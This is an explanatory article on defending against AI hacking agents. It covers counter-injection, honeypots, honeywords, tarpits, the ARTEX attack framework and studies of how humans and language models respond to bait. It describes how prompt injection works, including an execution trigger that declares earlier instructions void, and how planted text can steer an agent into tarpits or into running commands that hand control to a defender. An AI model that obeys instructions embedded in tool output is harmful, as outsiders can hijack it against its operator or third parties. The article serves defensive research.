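# Deception and Counter-Injection Against AI Hacking Agents

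## How hacking agents work and where they can be misled

In deception against AI hacking agents, the owner of a computer system misleads an AI program that is breaking into it. The agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) connected to hacking tools, and it plans and carries out the intrusion with little or no human direction. Its information about the target comes mainly from what the target's computers send back, so a defender who controls those computers can plant things for it to find. These can include a password that opens nothing and sets off an alarm, a server that only exists to keep an intruder busy, or an instruction for the model to give up. Planting such instructions is called *counter-injection*, and it is the defensive use of a trick that more often works against the owners of AI systems.

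Security teams have used decoys against human intruders for more than twenty years, but hiding instructions for AI agents in a decoy's replies is newer. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an early design, Mantis, and reports laboratory tests of it. Since August 2026, defenders have also had many real attackers to try such methods on, because criminals and state-backed groups have used ARTEX, a freely available attack agent, against banks, software companies and governments.

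### A break-in, one command at a time

An attacking agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a *harness*, an ordinary program that finds any command in that text, runs it, and returns the output to the model along with a record of what has happened so far. Pasquini and colleagues describe a cycle of three stages: the agent assesses its situation and chooses an action, the action runs and the target responds, and the agent reads the response and adjusts its plan. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its objective or runs out of time or steps.

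Suppose someone gives an agent the web address of a small freight company and asks for its customer list. The model first proposes a port scan, which checks what services a machine offers to the network. The harness runs the scan and finds a website, a file server and a database. The model then requests the website's pages. In the page source, a programmer's comment mentions a folder of old backups. The model requests the folder and gets a settings file in which someone left a database password. It uses the password to log in to the database and requests a list of tables. One is named "customers". The agent copies it, writes a short report for its operator and stops.

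The agent sent six commands and got six replies, all from the freight company's own machines. The text of those replies was the model's only view of the network, and it chose each next step from that text. If the company had written the comment as bait, filled the database with invented customers and put a marked password in the settings file, the agent's record of the job would look the same, but an alarm would have gone off in the company's office.

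Pasquini and colleagues put this in symbols. At step $t$ the agent $A$, with objective $obj_A$, meets the environment in state $env^t$ and takes an action $a^t$, which moves the environment to its next state:

$$A(obj_A,\ env^t,\ t) \xrightarrow{\ a^t\ } env^{t+1}$$

The Mantis defence replaces $env^t$ with $\mathrm{Mantis}(env^t)$, an altered version of whatever part of the environment the defender controls. It doesn't change the agent or its objective. The defender doesn't need access to the attacker's computer, and doesn't need to know which model the agent uses or which of the system's flaws it is looking for.

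The defender doesn't control everything an agent reads. Some of it comes from elsewhere, such as public registration records, lookup sites or files on the attacker's own disk. The defender's replies also vary in how much text they can hold. A port scan returns little more than numbers and a service's short greeting, while a web page or error message has room for paragraphs. But a suspicious agent has few independent ways to check what it reads. If it doubts a password, it can try it, but the result also comes from the defender's machine.

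*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on AI for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses before criminals do. Early systems such as PentestGPT could reason about strategy, but a human had to type the commands and relay the results. Later systems run the tools themselves and divide the work among several agents, and the most recent are trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for attacks that verifiably succeed. These changes made the systems far more capable, but they also made people less likely to see the raw output. Someone pasting results by hand could notice if a login greeting contained instructions addressed to a chatbot.

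### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, a person types the text into the model's input, for instance through a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the model encounters the text in a web page, file or database while doing another task. The familiar victim is a user whose assistant reads a malicious page, but in counter-injection the defender targets an attacker's hacking agent. Counter-injection is nearly always indirect because the defender can reach the agent's model only through the server's replies.

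Pasquini and colleagues divide an injection into two parts. The *target instructions* state in plain language what the injector wants done. The *execution trigger* is a phrase that gets the model to treat those instructions as a command rather than as page content, typically by declaring all earlier instructions void.

This crude-looking device works because a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The operator's orders, the record of earlier steps and the latest output from the target are all in that sequence, and the same network processes all of it to produce what comes next. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give an operator's text priority over text from tools. But models learn that priority from examples, so it can fail on wording that the examples did not cover.

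Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into something like a login form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, which the database then runs. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database determines the command before it processes the data. A language model has no such stage, because the same computation interprets the data and determines what to do about it. An agent is also only useful if what it reads affects what it does. An agent that disregarded everything in the settings file would have missed the password. Programmers can limit the damage by restricting what the harness will execute, but injected text can still influence the model.

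### Obeying and believing

An agent can go wrong in two ways here, and evidence about one tells you rather little about the other. It can *obey* planted instructions, or it can *believe* planted evidence. (Both verbs are shorthand for behaviour. An agent believes in a password if it goes on to act as though the password were real.)

The freight company could use its settings file against an agent in two ways. It could add a line ordering any AI that reads the file to drop its task. An agent that stops has followed text from a stranger's file instead of its operator's order. The company could instead add only a false password. An agent that uses the password to log in to a decoy database and steal ten thousand invented customer records is still following its operator's order. Its reasoning may be sound, but it has false information about the company.

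One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the action would serve the operator if everything the planted text asserts were true. Trying the password would, but dropping the task would not, because the order to drop it asserts nothing about the company or the customer list. Some planted text fits both cases. A forged note from the operator announcing a change of plan is false evidence about who is speaking, and an agent that believes the note has good reason to obey it.

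The distinction between obeying planted instructions and believing planted evidence matters most for how long a defence is likely to last. Developers have strong commercial reasons to stop models from obeying instructions in tool output, since criminals can use the same weakness to hijack ordinary office assistants. A model that reliably ignored such instructions would make much counter-injection useless, but it would still have to learn about its target from the target. Credulity about evidence is probably harder to train away, because real systems often contain forgotten passwords and old backups, and an agent that avoids anything that looks convenient will miss real openings.

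*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) cites experiments in which agents followed instructions inserted into tool output, and others in which agents kept acting on false evidence after they had identified the trap. So an agent that can recognise a decoy may not avoid it.

### ARTEX

In July 2026, a Chinese developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub as a tool for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from mid-November, describes a program that turns a goal stated in ordinary language into commands. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one, which may be Claude, GPT, or an open or Chinese model. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. They are capable and fairly cheap, and they showed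 no visible guardrails when the attacker presented the job as penetration testing.

ARTEX runs the same loop but divides the work among several agents. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that a planner agent picks the next step, worker agents run the tools, and every result feeds a shared graph of machines and findings. A false result in that graph could presumably distort every later plan that draws on it. Wiz also found that, before attacking, the agent downloaded a site's JavaScript, configuration files and API documentation within minutes of first contact. The FBI lists administrator passwords left in JavaScript among the openings that ARTEX users exploited. The site's owner writes all of those files, so they are also natural places to plant misleading content.

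Attackers adopted the tool within weeks. Roh and colleagues, drawing on Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) and on Microsoft's investigations, date its use by criminals and spies to late August. According to the FBI, attackers who used it against financial institutions in South Korea took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to speed up a compromise of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. The group then abused application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments. The FBI reports that the ConnectWise compromise gave access to more than 2,250 downstream customer environments, and that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged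 access in under three hours.

The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, after the bank attacks described in The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), but this made little difference. Wiz counted more than 12,000 copies on other GitHub accounts by then, and Cox (2026), in *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere*, spoke to several people who were still sharing it. In late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused it. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) lists a second framework, CyberStrikeAI, alongside it.

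Intrusions of this kind seem to get little human attention, judging by the campaign described in CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that one operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and that planning alone used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (text that the model reads) in a single intrusion. Much of that total was probably the same history sent again at every step, but no operator could have read more than a small fraction of it. The agents also avoided machines running security software that monitors for intruders, and that choice was likewise based on information from the victim's network.

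ARTEX also sometimes accepts planted evidence. Roh and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash against vulnerable web applications in which they had planted decoys and fake secrets. In 30 of 120 attempts, it reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine, although its brief had asked it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify them. In 20 of those 30 cases it had no working exploit, and in five it labelled some other item a decoy in its report. The true rate of false findings may be higher than a quarter, because the scoring captured only one value per run, and it may differ for other models. An operator with 200 targets has little time to work out which reported secrets are real.

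### From false information to counterattack

The defences that exploit these weaknesses differ most in where they take effect, and the mildest affect only the defender's own system. An owner can set out honeypots (decoy services with no legitimate use) and honeytokens (fake passwords or keys whose use reveals an intruder), return false data, or answer slowly. Roh and colleagues delay each deceptive answer by two to four seconds. Once a client has revealed itself as an intruder, their router sends all its new requests to a *shadow copy*, an isolated clone of the real service where even a working exploit reaches nothing of value. These measures rely on the intruder believing what it sees, and most of them would work on a human too.

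Planted instructions go further because they are meant to change how a program behaves on someone else's computer, although they reach it only in replies it requested. Some defenders plant text on a forbidden subject, hoping that a model with safety training will refuse to continue. Pasquini and colleagues use the term *passive defence* for drawing the agent into a loop of pointless actions, a *tarpit*, and increasing the amount of text it must process in each round. The attacker then loses time, and also money if the model's provider charges by the token. But Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports Amazon's finding that some ARTEX users steal access keys for AI models and run their agents on the stolen accounts, in which case the key's owner would pay for the tarpit.

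The most aggressive response is *active defence*, or counterstrike, in which planted instructions lead the agent to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. The defender can then gather intelligence about the intruder, shut the campaign down or move further into the attacker's network. Hacking agents are unusually exposed to this because they are built to run commands without asking anyone. But breaking into an attacker's computer may itself be a crime. Intruders also often work through machines they have already taken over, so the counterstrike may hit another of their victims.

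## Honeypots and other decoys before AI attackers

Designers built the first honeypots, honeytokens and tarpits with worms, password thieves and human intruders in mind. Most relied on the premise that legitimate users of a network have no reason to touch a decoy. Srinivasa (2023) gives the strict version, in which any communication with a honeypot counts as hostile.

The premise is attractive because ordinary intrusion detection produces many false alarms. A company's real servers handle thousands of legitimate logins a day, and software that looks for suspicious logins will flag plenty of harmless ones. *‘Know Your Enemy’*, a guide to honeypots, compares this to car alarms, which go off so often for no reason that people ignore them. If the freight company from the earlier example sets up a second database that none of its staff or programs use, a single connection to it is worth investigating.

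Contact with a decoy, though, shows only that someone or something reached a system it had no need to use. The source could also be a researcher or a badly configured printer. The premise probably holds best deep inside a private network, which few outsiders reach, and some of the designs below relax it or do without it.

### Honeypots

A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates the outside of a service. It might show a login prompt, record every password visitors try, and let nobody in. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real computer that its owner lets intruders take over. Riden and Seifert describe putting a "honeywall" between such machines and the internet to collect evidence. It also logs the attacker's keystrokes, since an encrypted connection would otherwise hide the commands.

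Cowrie, a popular free honeypot, sits between the two. It imitates a Linux machine reached over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling such machines remotely. An intruder who guesses a password gets a command line, but the machine behind it is mostly simulated. In January 2018 Cowrie emulated 34 commands, some only partly, and its developers added new ones as attackers used them.

How much a honeypot lets visitors do determines what its owner learns. In 2024, a team at Delft University of Technology that included Griffioen put 278 database honeypots on the internet for 20 days. The 220 low-interaction ones recorded persistent password guessing and scans from about 3,000 addresses. The team needed the other 58, which let visitors do more, to see what attackers did to a database once they could reach it.

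More realism usually means more risk and more work, according to *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models. An intruder who controls a real machine can use it against other people. *Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018) reports that many owners won't accept the chance that their honeypot will send spam, spread malware or help knock a website offline. Emulation reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a flaw in versions of Cowrie before 2.9.0, whose imitation download commands sent real requests to other computers with no rate limit. An intruder could have used the decoy to flood someone else's server.

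### Honeytokens and honeywords

A honeytoken avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't have to imitate a machine. Miessler's *Implementing Honeytokens, Honeynets, and Honeytraps With Zero Budget* suggests leaving a comment in a website's source code that looks like a programmer's reminder to remove a master cookie (a cookie is a small piece of data that a browser sends to identify its user). No real user has that cookie, so if it appears in the site's traffic, someone has read the comment and tried the cookie. If the owner puts each token in only one place, the alarm also shows where the intruder has been. An intruder who reads the comment but doesn't try the cookie won't trigger the alarm.

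Honeywords are decoy passwords stored for every account on a system. Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed them in *Honeywords* as a defense against thieves who copy a site's password file. Such a file normally holds hashes, scrambled values that the site computes from the passwords, and a thief can recover many of the passwords by hashing guesses until one matches. With honeywords, the site stores 20 entries for each user, 19 of them decoys, so a thief who cracks all 20 still has to guess which is real.

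The login server has no record of which entry is real, because a thief who broke into the server could read it. Suppose a clerk at the freight company logs in and the password matches entry 7 on the clerk's list. The server sends the clerk's username and the number 7 to a separate, well-protected machine, the *honeychecker*, which stores only the number of the correct entry for each user. If the numbers differ, the honeychecker raises an alarm. The owner can then block the login or let it proceed on a honeypot. Someone who steals only the honeychecker's records gets entry numbers but no passwords, so they can't log in as anyone.

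Juels and Rivest measure the quality of the decoys by the best chance any thief has of picking the real password, given that the thief tries at all. They call a method $\varepsilon$-flat if that chance is $\varepsilon$. With $k$ entries and perfect decoys,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

so the thief gets caught 95% of the time. Much weaker decoys would still catch someone who breaks into accounts in bulk. If a thief could pick correctly three times in four, the chance of getting through ten accounts without an alarm would be $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, assuming that the guesses are independent.

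The premise that legitimate users don't touch decoys is weaker here, because a clerk can mistype a password and enter a decoy. For passwords that end in three digits, Juels and Rivest suggest making the endings of all the entries differ by multiples of 13. If the real password ends in 413, decoys might end in 283 or 738. Getting one digit wrong, or swapping two neighbouring digits, never changes a number by a multiple of 13, so neither mistake can produce a decoy. Deliberate false alarms are harder to prevent. If the decoys are small variations on the real password, anyone who knows that password can guess a decoy and submit it.

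The 5% figure also assumes that the thief knows nothing else about the user. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) considers thieves who already have the same users' passwords from other sites. For passwords that users choose, no existing method of making decoys kept both false alarms and missed thefts close to their ideal rates. This is a serious weakness because people reuse passwords, so a thief can look for the entry that resembles an old one. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major login platform has adopted honeywords. It attributes this to the lack of a standard way to add them to common login systems, the false alarms, and competition from defences that security teams already know how to run.

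### Tarpits

A tarpit is meant to waste an attacker's time, so it doesn't need to imitate anything convincingly. *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea* describes an early one, which Liston wrote when worms were scanning the internet for machines to infect. Before a network delivers a message to an address, its equipment sends out a request to find the machine with that address. LaBrea monitors these requests. If the same request repeats over several seconds without a reply, LaBrea treats the address as free and replies with a made-up machine, which the worm then connects to.

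The connection stays open because a standard feature of internet traffic lets a busy receiver make the sender wait. The documentation for iptables, the Linux firewall tool, describes a similar trap, which accepts a connection and immediately reports that it has room for zero bytes. The sender stops transmitting data and checks again every one to four minutes. The trap ignores requests to close the connection, so the sender is stuck for 12 to 24 minutes, while the defender's machine sets aside no resources for the connection.

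On the day that news of LaBrea reached a mailing list for network operators, Greenwell (2001) replied that someone would simply add a timeout to their scanner. A timeout does free the scanner, with the small drawback that it will also give up on some real machines that are slow.

### Moving an attacker instead of refusing one

All these decoys work only if an intruder finds them. An intruder who already knows the real server's address can go straight to it without encountering a decoy. Two later designs address this by diverting suspicious visitors from the real service.

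*Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that first filters out known attacks. The remaining traffic passes through anomaly detectors, which the owner deliberately makes oversensitive. Requests that look normal go to the ordinary program, and the rest go to the *shadow*, a version of the same program with extra checks built in. The shadow shares the ordinary program's data, so an attack designed for that particular site should behave as it would on the ordinary program.

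Their prototype protected the Apache web server and the Firefox browser against buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more data than the program reserved memory for and overwrites the neighbouring memory. The shadow version surrounds each reserved block of memory with pages that nothing may write to, so an overflow hits one of those pages and triggers an error. The operating system then discards every change the request made to memory, and the filter can block later similar requests. If no error occurs, the changes stand and the visitor gets a normal answer after a slight delay.

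A shadow honeypot is designed to serve legitimate users who arrive by mistake, so it doesn't depend on them staying away. This is practical because few requests take the slower route through the shadow. The extra checks cut Apache's speed by about 20%, but the shadow could still process around 1,300 requests a second, and the sensitive detectors sent it less than one false alarm a minute on a full gigabit connection. Its main limits were that the prototype caught only memory errors and couldn't reverse a change that a request had already made on another computer, such as a separate database server. The shadow copies that Roh and colleagues use against AI agents differ in this last respect because they are isolated clones.

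Honey-patches, which appeared in 2014, divert attackers at the exact line of code where a flaw used to be. An ordinary security patch has an awkward side effect: the attack fails visibly, and the attacker moves on to look for another flaw. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* illustrates the alternative with a program that reads item `i` from a list `a`. The flawed version never checks whether the list is that long. A normal patch adds the check and stops the program if the request goes too far. The honey-patch has the same check with a different consequence:

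```
if (i ≥ length(a))
    fork to decoy();
read a[i]
```

"Fork" means the running program copies itself. The attacker's connection continues in the copy, inside an isolated decoy, and the attack appears to have worked. The copy would otherwise contain everything in the server's memory, including other people's data, so the owner has to remove the secrets before the attacker can look around. The premise still holds here in a narrower form, because normal visitors have no reason to request an item beyond the end of the list. But a honey-patch works only for flaws that someone has already found and fixed, whereas a shadow honeypot can catch an attack on an unknown flaw if the attack causes an error it checks for.

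### Planning the deception

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes Engage, a framework for planning encounters between intruders and decoys. Defenders choose an objective, such as exposing an intruder or learning the intruder's methods, and work out what the intruder would have to see and do for that to happen. They also decide in advance when to end the operation.

*Deception for the Cyber Defender* distinguishes two kinds of deception. Ambiguity deception increases doubt by offering several possible truths, while misdirection reduces doubt by drawing attention to one falsehood. The freight company could set up ten databases that all seem to hold its customer list, or a single one that looks certain to hold it. An owner who wants to slow intruders down may not mind if they suspect a trap, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which suspicion alone slowed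 professional hackers. An owner who wants to study an intruder for weeks needs the single convincing database.

A case from January 2026 resembles the second approach. Hackers announced that they had broken into Resecurity, an American security company. Resecurity replied that it had noticed them probing its systems weeks earlier and had let them into an isolated environment full of fake customer and payment records, where it watched them work. This is the company's own account, and it has a strong interest in people believing it over the hackers' version.

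### Fingerprinting

Attackers have long looked for signs that a machine is a decoy, a practice called fingerprinting. The survey by Bridges and colleagues mentions some that are easy to spot, such as small household devices that appear to run several databases and machines with far too little memory for what they are supposed to be. Owners also leave honeypots on their default settings. One study in the survey used 20 signatures to find more than 19,000 of them.

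Vetterl and Clayton found a more basic problem, which is that honeypots usually rely on ready-made software libraries to handle the network protocol, and these libraries don't behave exactly like the servers that the honeypots imitate. To find the differences for SSH, the researchers sent about 158 million test messages to 14 versions of real servers, honeypots and the library that those honeypots use. They scored how similar the responses were and kept the message that produced the most distinctive ones. They did the same for Telnet, an older remote-login protocol, and for web servers. Then they scanned most of the internet and sent the single best message to each machine that responded.

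They identified 7,605 honeypots at 6,125 addresses. A single message, sent without logging in, was enough to recognise about 98% of the SSH honeypots. One giveaway was the filler that SSH adds to bring a message up to the right length. The honeypots used random filler, as the official standard recommends, but OpenSSH, the real server they were imitating, had switched to zeros years before.

Of the 2,779 SSH honeypots, 27% had not been updated for at least 31 months. These all ran Kippo, whose developer had stopped work on it in 2015 and told people to use Cowrie, so the figure mainly reflects how many owners had never switched. Many Cowrie honeypots were also out of date, as only 53% included improvements from seven months earlier. Some owners had copied the same identification key, which should be unique, onto several honeypots, so an attacker who recognised one could recognise the others.

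The scan is also a counterexample to the strict premise, because it touched thousands of honeypots and was run by academics with their university's approval. The honeypots recorded nothing useful about it, so their owners wouldn't have known that a stranger had identified the decoys.

Cowrie's developers removed one giveaway by changing its filler to zeros, but Vetterl and Clayton could generate thousands of other distinguishing messages. They therefore argue that a honeypot should run the same protocol code as the real server, and they built a version of OpenSSH to put in front of Cowrie. Not everyone thought such fixes were worth the effort. The company behind MTPot, a honeypot for catching the Mirai worm, agreed that the weakness was real but pointed out that Mirai doesn't check for honeypots. OffSeq's *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* describes a similar attitude among operators whose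 honeypots mostly observe internet-wide scanning, even though some scanners now test for Cowrie by trying logins so unlikely that no real machine would accept them.

That seems reasonable for counting worms, but much less so for catching a careful intruder. AI agents may be more like careful intruders, since Cordeiro and colleagues found that agents given a list of known fingerprints recognise most honeypots. However, attackers who rely on fingerprinting have to check for a honeypot before they use a valuable technique, and if they avoid everything that looks slightly suspicious, they will also miss real targets.

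### Honeypots that run on language models

Language models made it possible for an emulated machine to respond to commands its programmers never anticipated. *HoneyGPT* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) connected ChatGPT to an imitation Linux command line. For each command the attacker types, the model produces the text a real machine would display, a note of what the command would have changed, and a score for the command's impact, from 0 for reading a file to 4 for deleting one.

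The notes keep HoneyGPT's responses consistent. If an attacker creates a file and lists the folder ten commands later, the file has to appear in the list, although no real folder exists. HoneyGPT therefore sends the accumulated notes and the session history back to the model with each new command. When the history gets too long, HoneyGPT drops the entries with the lowest scores, and the scores shrink with age so that old commands go first. Changing the imitated machine only requires a new description in the prompt. In a three-month test on the internet, HoneyGPT kept attackers in longer sessions than Cowrie did and captured more kinds of attack.

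The language model improves what the honeypot does after login, but an attacker can fingerprint the honeypot before logging in. HoneyGPT reuses Cowrie's component for handling network connections, so a test like Vetterl and Clayton's would presumably still recognise it. Bridges and colleagues likewise conclude that language models don't remove some of the old giveaways, and they found only incremental progress in real deployments.

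Bridges and colleagues think part of the trouble is which attackers the honeypots target. Most traffic that reaches a honeypot comes from simple scripts, which would behave the same way with a much cheaper decoy, while a skilled human will probably see through a simulated machine. They argue that the best target is a language-model attacker, because a decoy could occupy it for a long time and run up its operator's bill. They had little traffic of that kind to study in 2025, well before ARTEX appeared.

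## How human intruders and AI agents respond to bait

Researchers long studied how people respond to decoys mainly by leaving honeypots on the internet, where they had little idea who was visiting, or by setting simplified tasks for students. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes a more demanding experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers.

### Professional hackers on a network full of decoys

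Each participant spent a day exploring a copy of the same simulated company network, playing a spy group that already had a foothold there. Every copy had 50 real computers. Some also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but no attack on them ever worked. Some participants' instructions also included the sentence "There may be deception on the network." The researchers varied the decoys and the warning independently, which gave them four groups.

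Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 participants. The table shows two of their measures. The first is the average number of alerts from EternalBlue attacks on real machines, several of which were vulnerable to this well-known Windows exploit. The second is the average number of successful attacks of any kind that participants reported.

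| Decoys | Warning | Participants | EternalBlue alerts on real machines | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

The decoys were crude, but they fooled nearly everyone. Half the machines were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a particular machine targeted a decoy, so participants did no better than chance at avoiding them. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

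People who faced decoys without a warning tended to keep trying attacks that could not work. Their screens showed about 3,000 EternalBlue failure messages in total, compared with roughly 1,100 in each of the other groups. In earlier pilot studies, unwarned participants doubted their tools and their own skill before they doubted the network. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for existing beliefs.

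The warned group that faced decoys made the least progress, though a warning might be expected to help an attacker. They set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the unwarned group, apparently because some went looking for the deception. They were then more careful, and only 11 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned. But they had also become suspicious of real machines. The participant who had spotted some decoys wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

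A warning about decoys that didn't exist had less effect. Some people in that group blamed their failures on imaginary traps. The group reported fewer successes on average than the group with neither decoys nor a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence that decoys slow people down is fairly strong because it comes from several independent kinds of data. I am less confident about the benefit of warning them. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out the non-significant pairwise results to save space, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance. The published accounts also seem to conflict on one point. In the 2021 analysis, warned participants triggered more alerts by touching and scanning decoys, but *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes a passage from Ferguson-Walter's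 earlier thesis in which the unwarned group triggered more of them.

The participants also risked nothing by getting caught, and they had one day for a job that more than half of them said would normally take at least a week. A criminal with more time and more to lose might check more carefully. But many commercial decoys are much more convincing than these, because an intruder can log in to them and appear to succeed.

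### Experiments on attackers' biases

The Tularosa researchers identified the biases afterwards, to explain what people had done. ReSCIND, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, set out to trigger such biases deliberately. IARPA's *ReSCIND* (2024) describes the aim as supplementing the usual technical defences with ones that exploit attackers' cognitive biases.

One contractor, Charles River Analytics, tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. According to IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets*, 34 participants did hacking tasks while threatened with a loss of resources. Another study, also with 34 participants, tested base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge something by what it looks like and ignore how rare it is. It placed vulnerabilities where they didn't belong. An attacker might see a vulnerability that almost no modern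 company would have left in place, and attack it because it looks just like the ones in training exercises.

Charles River Analytics, a contractor describing its own results, reports that it could identify people who were susceptible to particular biases and change how they attacked. It says its studies of loss aversion and representativeness (the family of errors that includes base-rate neglect) were the most effective. SRI, another team in the programme, ran online hacking games in spring 2025, with 11 hours of play per participant, to study anchoring, confirmation bias and loss aversion. Another team, led by GrammaTech, examined overconfidence and the wish to avoid detection.

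This may not apply to AI agents. A defence based on loss aversion works by giving attackers something they don't want to lose, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a model. Models learn from human writing and may reproduce some human errors, but researchers would have to test each bias separately. The most direct comparison so far addresses the simpler question of whether people and models choose to attack the same bait.

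### The same questionnaire for people and models

*Honeyquest* (2024), by Kahlhofer and colleagues, introduced a quick way to measure how tempting a decoy is without building it. Participants read short texts that an intruder might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply, and mark the lines they would attack and the lines they think are traps. Each text contains one of 25 deception techniques, one of 19 real weaknesses, or neither. Participants practise on eight examples and then answer the rest in random order. The study collected answers from 47 people.

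In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton, who work for Horizon3, a firm that sells attack-simulation tools, later gave 174 of these texts to 21 language models. They collected 10,962 answers, three from each model for each text. Horizon3's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*, reports that the models marked the planted bait for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people, and found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr summarizes the research paper and gives the same figures, to the nearest point or so.

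Horizon3 takes this as evidence that AI attackers are much easier to catch. But much of the difference may just come from models marking more lines overall, which would raise their scores for both traps and real weaknesses. People attacked real weaknesses 7 percentage points more often than traps, while models attacked the two about equally often. So neither group was good at telling them apart, and the models were far more willing to attack. Separating willingness from poor judgement would also require knowing how often each group marked harmless lines, which the white paper doesn't report.

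The explanation may not matter to a defender who only wants an alarm, because an agent that attacks everything will hit the bait. It matters more to a defender who hopes to draw the agent away from something valuable. When a text contained a trap, people attacked the real weakness 22% less often, but Horizon3 found no significant change for models. The white paper attributes this to agents working in parallel, which lets them attack both the trap and the real weakness.

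The questionnaire is a poor test of that explanation, because a model can mark a decoy without giving up the chance to mark the real target. On a live system, a convincing decoy can use up steps an agent would otherwise have spent on the real target. As hrbrmstr points out, the models answered a single prompt without tools or memory, and the test covers only the first look at a system. It can show what a model is inclined to attack, but not what happens after the attack fails or the password opens an empty database.

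### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

One of the texts shows a web server running Apache 1.0.3, a very old version. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the line might be a honeypot "but worth probing", and marked it for attack. Horizon3 calls this the recognition–action gap. When models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a trap, they still attacked it 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20% of the time.

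The 73% figure is only about five points below the rate for all traps, so suspicion seems to have made little difference. But it may overstate how often models attack traps they suspect. The white paper illustrates the figure with three quotations, and only the one about Apache shows a model attacking a line it suspected. In another, Kimi K2.5 identifies two lines as decoys, then attacks a third without suspecting that it is also a trap. In the remaining one, Claude Opus 4.8 writes that nothing looks like deliberate bait. If the researchers counted cases like Kimi's as recognised traps, some of the 73% would be ordinary mistakes.

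Horizon3 also reports almost no correlation between recognition and avoidance ($r = 0.08$, $p = 0.73$). The correlation appears to be calculated across the 21 models. If so, models that mention traps more often don't fall for fewer of them, but a model's suspicion of a particular line could still affect what it does with that line.

hrbrmstr argues that a model can attack something it has just called a honeypot because models don't really think and the drive for reward makes them bad at resisting bait. On this view, the statement about the honeypot and the decision to attack are both plausible text, and they don't have to be consistent.

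It may also be a sensible decision. Suppose an attacker thinks that a password has probability $q$ of being a trap. If it's real, using it gains the attacker $V$, and if it's a trap, using it costs $C$. Trying the password is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)V > qC$$

An attacker who is 80% sure that the password is fake should still try it if the loss from getting caught is less than a quarter of the gain from a real password. In the questionnaire, this loss, $C$, is zero, so a model trying to find weaknesses should mark every line that has any chance of being real, however suspicious it looks.

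The people also faced no consequences, yet they marked fewer traps. They may have brought habits from jobs in which setting off an alarm matters, or they may have missed lines that the models noticed. An experiment could penalize both groups for touching a trap and test whether the gap closes. If models still attacked most of the traps they had identified, that would be much better evidence of a defect in their reasoning.

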